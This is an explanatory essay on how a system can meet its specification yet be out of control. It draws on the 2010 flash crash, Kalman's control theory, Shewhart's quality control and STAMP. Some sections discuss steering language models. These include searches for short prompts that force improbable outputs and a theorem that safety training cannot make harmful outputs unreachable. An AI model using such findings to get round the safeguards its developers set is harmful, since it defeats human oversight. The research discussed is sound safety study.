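# When a system that behaves as designed can still be said to be out of control

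## What it means to behave as designed, and what it means to be controlled

To control something is, roughly, to be able to direct what it does. People mostly speak of losing control when something goes wrong, such as when a brake fails, a valve sticks open or a pilot faints. But they can also lose control of a system when every part works and the system meets its specification, the written or coded statement of what it should do. It can still produce an outcome that nobody chose and nobody could stop in time. Engineers, judges, military lawyers, AI researchers and philosophers have all dealt with such cases, and they use the word "control" differently. Language models raise the question in a new form, because a model can do very well at the task its developers trained it on and also turn out to have abilities they did not expect.

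### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The US stock market's flash crash of 6 May 2010 is a well-documented case. That afternoon the main share indices, already down more than 4%, fell another 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as fast. The Dow Jones Industrial Average dropped nearly 1,000 points and closed 348 down. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulate US share and futures markets, published a joint account that October. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) contains an edited summary of it.

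The staff traced the fall to a mutual fund company that wanted to hedge a large shareholding. At 2:32 p.m. the company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that follow the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It set the program to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". The sale took about twenty minutes. The company had previously taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts of a similar order, when it entered some trades by hand and sold others through algorithms that used price, time and volume.

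High-frequency traders, firms that use computers to buy and sell very fast and seldom hold anything for long, bought many of the first contracts and soon began to sell them on. Between 2:41 and 2:44 these firms traded nearly 140,000 contracts while cutting their holdings by only about 2,000. All this trading counted as volume, and the program sold faster as volume rose, even though volume was a poor guide to how many people wanted to buy. By 2:45:28 the standing orders to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day, and the E-Mini had lost more than 5% in four and a half minutes. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the E-Mini trades, then paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied and began to climb, and the program kept selling until about 2:51.

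How much of the fall the program caused is still disputed. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, replied that the seller accounted for less than 5% of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes, and that more than half of the order went through while the market was rising. The second point fits the staff's figures, which put about 35,000 of the 75,000 contracts before the market turned upward. The first point is weaker because a rule tied to the previous minute's volume lags when volume is climbing, so a share below 9% is roughly what it would produce. The staff had in any case blamed the program together with other sellers. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) read the findings as showing that "there was no one culprit".

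In *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023) estimated how large a fall such an order should produce, using a formula they had calibrated on about 400,000 large orders in US shares. The formula predicts a fall of 0.61%, but the actual fall was 5.12%. They suggest that the speed of selling explains the difference. The company sold about fifteen times faster than was usual for orders of that size, and in one model of trading the temporary effect on price grows in proportion to speed. However, fifteen times 0.61% is about 9%, which is more than the actual fall. Kyle and Obizhaeva call this part of their discussion speculative.

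In 2015 the US government alleged that Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, had contributed to the crash by "spoofing", placing large orders that he did not want filled. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined the order book millisecond by millisecond and judged it highly unlikely that his orders caused the crash. They found the staff's explanation consistent with the data, but noted that analysts do not have the specifications of the trading programs active that day. Menkveld and Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, offer suggestive evidence that the trading that normally keeps prices aligned across markets had broken down.

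None of these explanations requires the selling program to have malfunctioned, and much of the rest of the market also seems to have run normally. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined every E-Mini trade over four days and found that high-frequency firms did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. CME Group reported that its own safeguards "operated as designed". In the share markets, many firms' systems paused themselves, as designed, once prices had moved past preset limits. Many of the firms then offered less or withdrew, and some shares had almost no real bids or offers left. Trades in those shares went through at a penny, or at $100,000, because the only remaining quotes were placeholders that dealers post far from the market price to meet a duty to quote at all times.

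### Three senses of "as designed"

The selling program behaved as designed, but that phrase can mean three things. It can mean that a system matches its specification. The company set the program to sell at 9% of recent volume, and it did. It can also mean that the system meets its objective, which is the result it is meant to produce or the quantity it is meant to raise or lower. This program was meant to sell 75,000 contracts, and it sold them all. Finally, it can mean that the system matches the intention of its makers or users, which is what they wanted, whether or not they wrote it down. The program did this only in part. The company wanted a hedge and got one, but it said that it had not meant to disrupt the market, and it can hardly have wanted to sell into a collapse.

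When a programmer writes out each step of a program, its specification and objective are nearly the same. They diverge once a machine learns. Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) describes machines that learned to play checkers. The programmer supplied a list of factors to weigh, such as the value of pieces and their mobility, and a method for adjusting the weights based on games won and lost. After ten to twenty hours of learning, a machine could beat the person who had programmed it. The machine followed its code and won games, so it met both its specification and its objective, but nobody had written down the strategy it played.

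In 2018, Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind distinguished three specifications of a system. The *ideal specification* is what the designers want. The *design specification* is what they actually use to build the system, such as the rule that scores its actions during training. The *revealed specification* is the description that best fits what the system does in practice. When the revealed specification differs from the design specification, the system is not doing what its builders told it to do, and tests against the design can in principle expose the fault. When the design specification differs from the ideal one, the system can pass every such test and still do the wrong thing. Conformance, meaning agreement between what a system does and a stated specification or objective, closes only the gap between design and behaviour. The program of 2010 conformed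 to its design, but if the staff were right, what the company had told it to do differed from what the company wanted.

Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), had warned of that gap in the journal *Science* in 1960. One of his examples is a bottle factory run for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt with a warehouse full of bottles that nobody will buy. Another is a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country really wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but sacrifices the nation. Wiener advised making sure beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

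People often quote that line without Wiener's condition. He was speaking of machines that act so fast and irrevocably that people lack the information to intervene before the action is over. A wrong purpose is much less dangerous in a machine that someone can watch and correct, but correction takes knowledge as well as power. Wiener compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, who may have sound muscles but cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position. Such an operator may have a working off switch but not know when to use it until it is too late.

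### Control as a relation

Wiener's patient shows why it is not enough to ask whether a system "is under control". Control is a relation with several parts, and a claim about it is incomplete until somebody fills them in. Four questions do this:

1. Who or what is the controller, the person, organisation or device that directs the system?
2. What is the controller supposed to control?
3. Toward what target?
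4. What power and what knowledge does the controller need?

In the flash crash, different parties controlled different things. The mutual fund company controlled the pace of its own sales. Its target was 9% of volume, it could choose the program and settings, and the rule required only a running count of trades. It did not control the price of the E-Mini, which its rule did not even take as an input. The exchange controlled whether E-Mini trades could go through at all. Its target was to keep a cascade of automatic sell orders from driving the price outside a band, which Kirilenko and colleagues give as six index points either way. It could see all the orders, and it could halt trading in its own market but not in others. The strangest prices of the day appeared in individual shares, after the E-Mini had already begun to recover. Circuit breakers covering the whole share market existed, but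 none of them tripped.

So whether the market was out of control at 2:45 p.m. depends on whose control is meant, and over what. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. It argues more generally that one group can be in control of a situation while another has lost it, and that someone can lose control at a lower level and keep it at a higher one. The exchanges could not prevent absurd trades that afternoon, but after the close they agreed with the industry's own regulator to cancel more than 20,000 of them.

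### How a language model is made

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its developers train it in stages, starting with pretraining, in which the model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of writing. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the prediction error. This error is the training objective, the quantity that training lowers or raises. A pretrained model continues text well but does not reliably answer questions or follow requests, so developers train it further on examples of instructions with good responses. They also train it on human preferences, where people compare answers and training favours the kind they choose, and on graded tasks, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programming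 problems with automatic tests, where training strengthens whatever led to a pass. The developers choose the data, the objectives and the procedure, but nobody writes the rules by which the finished model answers a question. This puts the developers in something like the position of Wiener's checkers programmer, with a vastly larger machine. Since the objective changes from stage to stage, anyone who claims that a model "meets its objective" also has to specify which objective they mean.

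### A doubt about the whole question

There is a serious case that "out of control" is just a dramatic name for a badly chosen specification. Arthur Samuel, who wrote IBM's checkers program, answered Wiener in *Science* within months, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* quotes part of his reply. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. Apart from occasional malfunctions, he argued, it puts out only what people have put into it. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer set. Two decades later Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, noted that Wiener himself had held a similar view in 1952, when he saw in the machine's dangers only "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings".

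The flash crash fits this reading well. A company chose a selling rule that ignored price and used it on an afternoon when traders were nervous and buyers already scarce. If the rule had included a minimum price, the program would have stopped selling when the market fell to it. The regulators' staff similarly warned that the automated sale of a large order can set off extreme price movements, especially if the algorithm does not take prices into account. AI researchers already have a plainer word, "specification", that seems to cover systems that do what their designers wrote instead of what they wanted. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, uses it as one of three categories of AI safety problems, along with robustness and assurance.

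The bottle factory is harder for Samuel to explain. Suppose two owners give their factories the same bad instruction. One walks through the warehouse every week, while the other has no means of seeing the stock until the bank calls. Their specifications are equally bad, but the first owner loses a week's bottles and the second loses the business. Samuel could reply that inspections and stopping rules belong in the specification too, so the second owner wrote a worse one. The reply works, but it stretches "specification" to cover everything a prudent person would have arranged. It also doesn't fit 2010 well, when many firms were each running a program to their own specification. The selling company's rule is the obvious one to blame, but the staff also found that many firms, each following its own precautions, had helped to empty the market by withdrawing at the same time. With a learned system,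 it is also hard to say exactly what people have "put in", since they chose the training procedure but did not write the weights.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists "defining the system's purpose" in one chapter and the assessment of loss-of-control risk in another, so researchers evidently find both terms useful, but the terms may still name the same mistake. To show that they differ, someone would have to identify a kind of power or knowledge that the people in charge lacked and that no better-written specification would have given them.

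## Control theory: whether the available inputs can steer the system

Control engineering may explain what power or knowledge is missing when a system behaves as designed but is out of control. Since about 1960, engineers have had exact tests for whether a controller can steer a system with the inputs it has, and whether its instruments give enough information to determine what the system is doing. Neither test depends on what the system was specified to do.

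### The parts of a control system

A room heated by a thermostat-controlled heater shows all the parts of a control system. *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (Kalman, 1960), which founded this branch of the subject, defines the *state* of a system as the smallest set of numbers needed now to predict how it will behave later. For a simple room, the air temperature is enough. The *input* is what the controller can change, here the heater's power, and the *output* is what it can measure, here the thermometer reading. The *reference* is the target, say 20°C. A *disturbance* is anything else that changes the state, such as a frost or an open window. *Feedback* means the controller sets the input according to the measured output, so the heater comes on when the reading falls below 20°C and goes off when it rises above.

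### Controllability, observability and stability

Kalman studied systems that obey linear equations. In today's notation they read:

x′ = Ax + Bu

y = Cx

Here x is the list of n state variables, x′ their rates of change, u the inputs and y the outputs. The matrix A describes how the state changes when the inputs are zero, B describes how the inputs affect that change, and C describes which combinations of state variables the instruments measure.

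Kalman called a state controllable if some input signal moves the system from that state to zero, which represents the target, in finite time. He called a system completely controllable if every state is controllable. For linear systems, this means that inputs can move the system from any state to any other in finite time. Observability is the corresponding property for measurement. A system is completely observable if its outputs over a finite interval, together with the known inputs, are enough to determine every state variable.

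A system is completely controllable exactly when the matrix formed by placing B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B side by side has rank n, meaning that its columns point in n independent directions. B gives the directions in which the input pushes immediately, AB gives the directions into which the system's own motion carries that push, and so on. The system is observable exactly when the matrix formed by stacking C, CA, CA², …, CAⁿ⁻¹ has rank n. Kalman proved the controllability test for systems with one input. Gilbert (1963), in *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems*, proved both tests for systems with several inputs and outputs, under a mild technical condition.

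A linear system is stable, in Gilbert's sense, if every eigenvalue of A has a negative real part. The eigenvalues are the rates at which the system's independent motions grow or shrink, so a stable system returns to rest after a push. Neither stability nor controllability implies the other: a bicycle falls over if left alone, but a rider can balance it, while a pendulum in a sealed box comes to rest even though nobody can reach it. One of Kalman's theorems connects the two properties: if a system is completely controllable, there is a best feedback rule for keeping the accumulated error small, and a system that follows this rule is stable. Feedback can therefore stabilize an unstable system that is completely controllable, provided the inputs can be as strong as necessary.

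In this theory the controller is whatever sets u, whether a person or a circuit. It has to control the whole state, and its target can be any state. Whether it can steer the system to that target depends on A and B, while whether it can determine the state from the outputs depends on A and C.

### An output on target and a state nobody can reach

A system with two state variables is enough to separate conformance from control:

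x₁′ = x₁

x₂′ = −x₂ + u

y = x₂

For example, x₂ could be the speed of a pump, u the motor setting, and x₁ a self-reinforcing vibration in the pump's mounting. The specification requires the output y to follow a reference r that may vary over time.

The controller can meet this specification exactly, so the output passes every test against it. When the controller sets u = r + r′, the error e = x₂ − r obeys e′ = −e. If the pump starts at the right speed, the error stays at zero. If it starts at the wrong speed, the error shrinks to less than a twenty-thousandth of its initial size by time 10.

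Meanwhile x₁ grows as x₁(0)eᵗ. If it starts at 0.001, it is about 0.02 at time 3, passes 1 just before time 7 and reaches about 22 at time 10. No choice of u affects x₁, and y contains no information about it.

The rank tests detect this. A has 1 and −1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, B is the column (0, 1) and C is the row (0, 1). AB is the column (0, −1), a multiple of B, so the controllability matrix has rank 1 instead of the required 2. CA is the row (0, −1), a multiple of C, so the system also fails the observability test. The eigenvalues are 1 and −1, and the positive one makes the system unstable.

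Engineers have made this mistake with real designs. Gilbert complained of numerous inaccurate stability analyses in the literature, and traced them to the habit of describing a system only by how its outputs respond to its inputs. Kalman's *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (1963) showed that such a description captures only the part of a system that is both controllable and observable. Gilbert said the rest could contain "hidden instabilities". He warned that when a hidden variable grows large, couplings that the model left out may begin to matter, or the machine may be physically damaged. The pump would probably stop holding its speed once its mounting shook hard enough, but that would be too late to serve as a useful warning.

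Friedland's textbook chapter *Controllability and Observability* sorts the parts of a system into four kinds by whether the input affects them and whether they show in the output. The vibration is of the worst kind, because the input does not affect it and it does not show in the output. If the regulators' staff were right about the flash crash, the price was of another kind, because the selling program affected it but it did not show in the output the program used.

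The pump shows that a system's output can conform to the specification without the system being under control. A specification that covered x₁ could still have exposed the problem. If this one had also required x₁ to stay below 1, the pump would have violated it at about time 6.9, and Samuel could say, as he did of machines in general, that the fault lay in what people had put into it.

However, the extra requirement changes neither B nor C, so it gives the operators no new knowledge of the pump or power over it. Without a sensor on the mounting, nobody can tell that the pump has broken the rule. With a sensor, the pump passes the observability test but still fails the controllability test, so the operators can watch the vibration grow but can't do anything about it. Samuel's defenders could again widen the specification, this time to include a sensor and a damper, but that amounts to demanding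 that the pump be observable and controllable. The complaint about a bad specification then depends on the idea of control that it was supposed to replace.

A system can fail the tests without being out of control in any worrying sense. Changing the first equation to x₁′ = −x₁ leaves both ranks at 1, but the vibration now dies away without any input. Engineers call a system stabilisable if everything its inputs cannot affect dies away like this. The original pump is dangerous because the vibration its inputs cannot affect grows.

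### Disturbances nobody predicted

The pump example has so far had no disturbances. Real systems have many, and feedback lets a controller deal with ones that nobody predicted. Suppose a room loses 0.1 kilowatts of heat for every degree Celsius it is warmer than the air outside, and its heater can supply up to 2 kilowatts. When it is 5°C outside, an average of 1.5 kilowatts keeps the room at 20°C. A timer set to supply that amount works until the weather changes. If the outside temperature falls to 0°C, the room cools to 15°C. A thermostat would run the heater for longer and keep the room at 20°C, even if nobody had forecast the cold, because it responds to the room's temperature and does not need to identify what changed it.

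The heater's power limits this range. Two kilowatts can keep the room at most 20 degrees warmer than the outside air, so when it is −10°C outside, the heater runs constantly and the room settles at 10°C. When it is 30°C outside, the thermostat can only turn the heater off. It is harder to say whether this kind of feedback can cope with new abilities in an AI system as well as changes in the weather.

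When a system is unstable, limited power also limits how long a controller can wait before acting. A version of the vibration that a controller can reach is x₁′ = x₁ + u, with u limited to between −1 and 1. This system passes the rank test, but the controller can push x₁ back to zero only while x₁ is below 1. Above 1, even the strongest push is weaker than the growth, so x₁ keeps growing. Kalman's paper gives the general result that, with bounded inputs, a controller can recover the unstable part of a system only from a bounded set of states. If nobody acts, a vibration that starts at 0.001 reaches 1 at about time 6.9. After that, the operators have lost control of it, even though the sensor, damper and specification haven't changed.

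In the 1950s, the British psychiatrist and cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby described the limits of regulation more generally in his law of requisite variety. Suppose a disturbance can take six forms, and each form leads to a different outcome under any single response. A regulator with one response gets six outcomes. With two responses it can reduce the number to three at best, and it needs six to hold the outcome constant. A regulator therefore needs enough distinct responses for the disturbances it faces, but they must also be the right ones, and it must choose correctly among them.

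A thermostat can satisfy the law of requisite variety with only two settings, because it switches many times a day and each pattern of switching is a different response to the weather. Chin and colleagues therefore count how often a system can intervene as part of its variety, along with its physical strength and whether its decision-making uses that strength. The selling program of 2010 had the wrong kind of variety, because it could sell at many speeds but had only one response to high volume, whoever was trading.

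### Measuring the reach of inputs to generative models

Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to language models and image generators. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys work that treats a language model as a dynamical system, with a state and inputs that change it. Nobody can write down useful matrices A, B and C for such a model, so researchers either prove general limits or measure what the inputs can do.

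*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure how well inputs can steer a language model. It treated the text so far as the state, up to ten tokens placed in front of it as the input, and the next token as the output. The researchers took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and searched for inputs that would make a chosen token the most likely to come next. They tested Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, three open models of the time. The search succeeded more than 97% of the time when the target was the token that actually came next in the passage, and at least 85% of the time when it was among the 75 tokens the model ranked most likely. For targets drawn evenly from the model's ranking of its whole vocabulary, the success rate for Falcon-7b was only 46%. Yet four or fewer added tokens were sometimes enough to make one of the least likely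 tokens the most likely.

These percentages are lower bounds, because a search can fail even when a suitable input exists. Bhargava and colleagues also proved that, under a certain condition, no input of a given length can produce a given output. The proof applies to a single self-attention layer, the component that combines information from different tokens in a text, not to a whole model.

Two later theorems about whole models seem to conflict because only one accounts for rounding. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that idealised GPT-style networks, whose inputs can be any real numbers, can almost always produce any output from some input. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) proves that a real transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can produce only a finite number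 of different sequences. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a model can distinguish only so many inputs of a given length. The number of possible output sequences multiplies with every extra token and soon exceeds the number of distinguishable inputs. Beyond a certain length, the share of sequences that any input can produce shrinks exponentially. This resembles Ashby's argument that a controller cannot get more distinct results than it has distinct inputs.

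Meyer and colleagues checked this on small models from the Pythia, Qwen-2.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 families, using inputs optimised to make the model reproduce a target text exactly. Success stayed high until the target reached a critical length, then collapsed. For Qwen-2.5, this critical length was almost exactly proportional to the length of the input. The simplest version of their formula gives a ceiling roughly 8 to 20 times too high, and a refined version gives one about 5 to 11 times too high.

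By Kalman's strict standard, no such model is completely controllable over all possible texts. This is less alarming than it sounds, because most long sequences of tokens are gibberish that nobody wants, and ordinary prose stayed reachable at greater lengths than random strings did. A more useful measurement would cover the outputs users might want, starting from conversations they might be in.

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) provides a toolkit for testing whether the available inputs can steer a model. The user picks a measurable attribute of the output, a set of possible requests and a set of possible conversation openings. The software samples openings and requests, runs the dialogues, and keeps only the attribute values that appeared from every sampled opening. A formula gives the number of samples needed. For example, if the attribute has ten possible values and the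 user wants 95% confidence of seeing every value that occurs at least 5% of the time, 104 dialogues per opening are enough. The formula can be used without knowing how the model works inside.

In the published experiments, a value counted as controllable if it could be reached from at least 90% of openings, with 95% overall confidence. One task was to write text at a requested level of formality, as scored by another model. The model being tested had up to five turns and received a correction after each miss. Without worked examples in the request, none of the three language models tested could cover the full range. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B could not. When asked for sentences with a given average word length, between 2 and 10 letters, Qwen3-4B covered 7% of the range, Gemma3-4B covered 61% and SmolLM3-3B covered 18%.

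The corrections were a form of feedback, and they worked unevenly. In one dialogue, the target formality for Qwen3-4B was about 26%. Its first reply scored 12%, and after one correction it scored 25%. In another, the target was about 96%. The first reply scored 99.7%, and after several corrections the score was still 99.6%, even though each correction described the error accurately. A thermostat avoids this problem because its designer knows that more heat makes a room warmer, whereas the user of a language model can't be sure what effect a correction will have.

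SmolLM3-3B provided a smaller example similar to the pump. When asked for an even or an odd number, it was right nearly every time on average, but it failed the controllability test. The test requires that the model can reach both kinds of number from nearly every opening, and the average can be high even if one kind is unreachable from a few openings.

The results for image generators show that being able to reach every output is not enough for control either. Cheng and colleagues call the colour saturation of images uncontrollable in their main text. Their appendix reports that two of the models, FLUX-s and SDXL, produced the whole range of saturation, but that the result had almost no correlation with the request. If the appendix is right, a user could get any saturation, but only with a table showing which request produces which result.

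All the language models in these experiments are small by current standards. Among Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the controllable range grew with size, so the failures may not carry over to the largest systems. Precision improved less. Given no examples, the 14-billion-parameter model still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.33 for random output.

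Developers can also use another kind of input, adding a chosen pattern to a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing text) to push it toward a concept. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, report that how well this works varies markedly from concept to concept. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) describes a way to predict from the first steps of an output whether such a push will succeed. The predictor, built on 1.4 million labelled outputs covering 150 concepts, scores about 0.7 out of 1 on concepts it was not trained on. This makes it useful, but much less conclusive than a rank test, which settles the question in advance.

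A user who can get any text out of a model can also get text that its developer wants to prevent. Jiang and Haghtalab conclude from their theorem that, in principle, safety training cannot make harmful outputs unreachable on the architectures they studied. They add that the theorem does not guarantee that anyone could find the necessary input with a feasible amount of computation. For the developer, control partly means keeping some outputs out of everyone's reach, whereas under Kalman's definition a system is controllable when inputs can steer it to any state.

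### Known models and chosen states

The theory may seem to assume too much. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) point out that controllability in the early theory relies on a known system and sufficient feedback. They argue that if the context changes, or nobody has limited what the system may do, it becomes impossible to design controls that limit its failures. Kalman wrote that any mathematical study of control has to be restricted to a certain class of models. A general-purpose AI system comes with no equations for such a model and no agreed list of states.

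The point about known models is the weaker half of the objection, since Cheng and colleagues get their guarantees from samples alone. Developers also know a language model better in one respect than most engineers know their machines, because they have every weight and can read all the text so far. But they lack a way to determine from these the things people care about, such as whether the model will follow an instruction in a setting nobody has tried. When a model sends emails or edits files, part of the relevant state also lies outside the computer.

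The choice of states is a more serious problem. An engineer who never thought of the vibration would model the pump with a single state, using the equation x₂′ = −x₂ + u and the output y = x₂. This model passes both rank tests, and no experiment on the motor setting and the pump's speed could refute it, because the vibration affects neither. The tests revealed the flaw earlier only because the model already included x₁ as a state.

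Measurements on AI systems have the same weakness. Cheng and colleagues state that their guarantees hold only for the attribute, requests and openings that the practitioner has chosen. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) scores a rewritten text on several attributes at once and measures the distance from what the user wanted, so a rewrite that reaches the requested reading level but shifts another scored attribute counts as an error. Changes in attributes that are not scored still go unnoticed.

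Chin and colleagues argue that the engineering definitions of control are too narrow, because teachers and political parties can be in control without the physical interventions those definitions require. They propose replacing these definitions with a broader account based on setting and achieving goals. This account fits teachers and political parties, but it has no equivalent of the rank test.

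The engineering definitions remain usable for AI if every claim specifies its inputs, its starting points and the quantities it covers. Passing a test supports a claim only about those quantities, so no number of passes could establish that a general-purpose model as a whole is under control. Failing a test can establish that a particular controller lacks control over a particular quantity, but only with the inputs tried. For example, SmolLM3-3B failed with the requests that Cheng and colleagues sampled, and its developers, who can also retrain it, might well succeed.

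## Quality control and system safety: meeting the specification while out of control

Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories defined control by what an observer can predict, thirty years before Kalman asked what inputs can do to a system. Shewhart worked on mass production, where a part can pass inspection and still be a sign of trouble. Safety engineers later worked on larger systems, such as spacecraft and airliners, and their idea of control is closer to steering. Under both definitions, a product can meet its specification while the process or system around it is out of control.

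### Prediction within limits

Shewhart (1931), in *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*, asked readers to write the letter *a* repeatedly, trying to make every copy the same. Nobody can do it, because the paper is uneven, the pencil lead varies and many smaller causes add their effects. Yet one person's letters vary within a range, and a reader can tell them from another person's. Shewhart concluded that a controlled quality always varies. He called a phenomenon controlled when past experience lets us predict, at least within limits, how it will vary in the future. Predicting within limits means stating, at least roughly, the probability that the phenomenon will fall inside them. Engineers now call this condition statistical control.

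Shewhart distinguished his definition of control from what he called a popular conception, "to make a thing the way we want to make it". He gave the example of a solar eclipse, which meets his definition because astronomers can predict its time very precisely, even though nobody can change when it happens. In a factory, however, predictions guide action. A result outside the predicted limits indicates that the routine has broken down, and the manufacturer then has to find the cause and remove it.

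Here the manufacturer controls a process, not any single part. It aims for steady variation around a standard, at a reasonable cost. To do this, it needs a record of past results and the ability to find and remove whatever disturbs the process.

### Control limits and tolerance limits

An engineer sets control limits by measuring how much a process has varied and, by Shewhart's usual rule, drawing lines three standard deviations above and below the average. Tolerance limits are part of the specification. The designer sets them according to how far a part can depart from its intended size and still do its job, regardless of how the machine behaves.

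Suppose a lathe makes pins with an average diameter of 10.00 mm and a standard deviation of 0.02 mm. The control limits are three standard deviations either side of the average, at 9.94 and 10.06 mm. If the diameters are normally distributed, about one pin in 370 will fall outside these limits by chance.

If the designer allows anything from 9.80 to 10.20 mm, a pin measuring 10.10 mm is acceptable. But it lies five standard deviations from the average, and an undisturbed lathe would make a pin that far out less than once in a million pins. Something has almost certainly changed; perhaps a tool has worn down. SAS, in its guide to these charts, calls such local and sporadic problems special causes. Common causes are problems inherent in the whole manufacturing system, such as inadequate product design.

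Now suppose the lathe runs as before but the designer allows only 9.98 to 10.02 mm. These limits are one standard deviation on either side of the average, so about 32% of the pins fail inspection. The process is just as predictable as before, so an engineer who searches for a special cause will find none.

| | Within tolerance | Outside tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| **Process in control** | The lathe runs steadily and the tolerance is 9.80 to 10.20 mm. Practically every pin passes. | The lathe runs steadily and the tolerance is 9.98 to 10.02 mm. About 32% of pins fail. |
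| **Process out of control** | A pin measures 10.10 mm and the tolerance is 9.80 to 10.20 mm. It passes, but the lathe needs attention. | A pin measures 10.10 mm and the tolerance is 9.98 to 10.02 mm. It fails, and the lathe needs attention. |

The pin that measures 10.10 mm meets its specification, even though the process that made it is out of control. If the tool keeps wearing, later pins may exceed the 10.20 mm limit. An inspector who checks only the tolerance won't learn of the problem until the first pin fails.

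The steady lathe with 32% rejects needs a different remedy, either a more precise process or a looser tolerance. Suppose the operator instead resets the machine after every pin, moving it by the full amount of the last error in the opposite direction. One pin's error has no bearing on the next, so each reset adds the old error to the new one. The variance doubles, the standard deviation rises from 0.02 to about 0.028 mm, and rejects climb from 32% to about 48%. Feedback kept a room warm through a cold spell, but it does harm here because the errors are random and do not last.

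Shewhart's definition has two limits outside the factory. It does not require the steady pattern to be good, so a road junction where about the same number of people die every year is in statistical control. It also depends on a long record of similar results, but a spacecraft lands only once, and an airliner may fly for months before it meets the combination of events that destroys it.

### Accidents as a failure to enforce constraints

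Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a model of accidents that does not depend on such a record. In STAMP, safety belongs to the system as a whole, and an accident happens when the people and devices in charge fail to keep the system within set bounds. Traditional methods, by contrast, are used to find the part that broke. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes the model and applies it to AI.

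A worker filling a tank illustrates the parts of the model. The *safety constraint* is a limit the system must respect, here that the liquid must not rise above the brim. A *control action* is a command that affects the process, such as closing the valve. *Feedback* is information returned from the process, such as a gauge reading. The *process model* is what the controller, here the worker, believes about the process, such as how full the tank is and how fast it is filling.

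A tank can overflow even when all its equipment meets its specification. Suppose the pump raises the level by 5% of the tank's height per minute, the gauge shows the level as it was a minute ago, and the valve takes 30 seconds to close. The worker's instructions are to close the valve when the gauge reads 95%. By then the tank is full, and liquid spills for at least the 30 seconds the valve takes to close. The pump, gauge, valve and worker all did what was specified, but nobody checked whether together they could keep the tank from overflowing.

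Leveson's method for finding such hazards in advance is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, showing who can command what and what information comes back. For each control action, they ask whether harm could follow if someone fails to take it, takes it when it is dangerous, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too late or too soon. Finally, they work out how each of these could happen.

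In STAMP, there can be controllers at many levels, from a valve's circuitry to company managers and regulators. They try to keep a process, which may include both machines and people, within its safety constraints. To do this, they need commands that take effect in time and feedback good enough to keep their process models accurate. This is less demanding than Kalman's controllability in that the controller of a tank only needs to keep the level below a limit, not be able to reach every possible level. But the controller must also have an accurate model of the process, which is assumed in Kalman's equations.

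### Mars Polar Lander

NASA lost contact with its Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999, as it was about to enter the Martian atmosphere. A review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the NASA centre in charge of the mission, reported in March 2000 that the lander was most probably lost because its descent engines shut down too early.

Each of the three landing legs had a sensor to detect contact with the ground. The flight software was to read the sensors 100 times a second and shut down the engines when any one of them indicated contact on two consecutive readings. Under the system requirements, the computer was not to use these readings until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, but the final software began using them at about 40 metres.

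The legs unfolded much earlier, at about 1,500 metres. Tests showed that the jolt could make a sensor indicate contact for two consecutive readings, and the software stored that result. When the check came on at 40 metres, the stored result would have shut down the engines at once, and the lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of the planned 2.4.

Engineers knew that the sensors could produce false signals, and the software was supposed to ignore them. But the system requirement did not mention these signals, and the more detailed software requirements omitted the rule about waiting until 12 metres. An early test with unfolding legs could have exposed the problem, but technicians had wired the sensors wrongly because of an error in the drawings, and nobody repeated the test after correcting the wiring.

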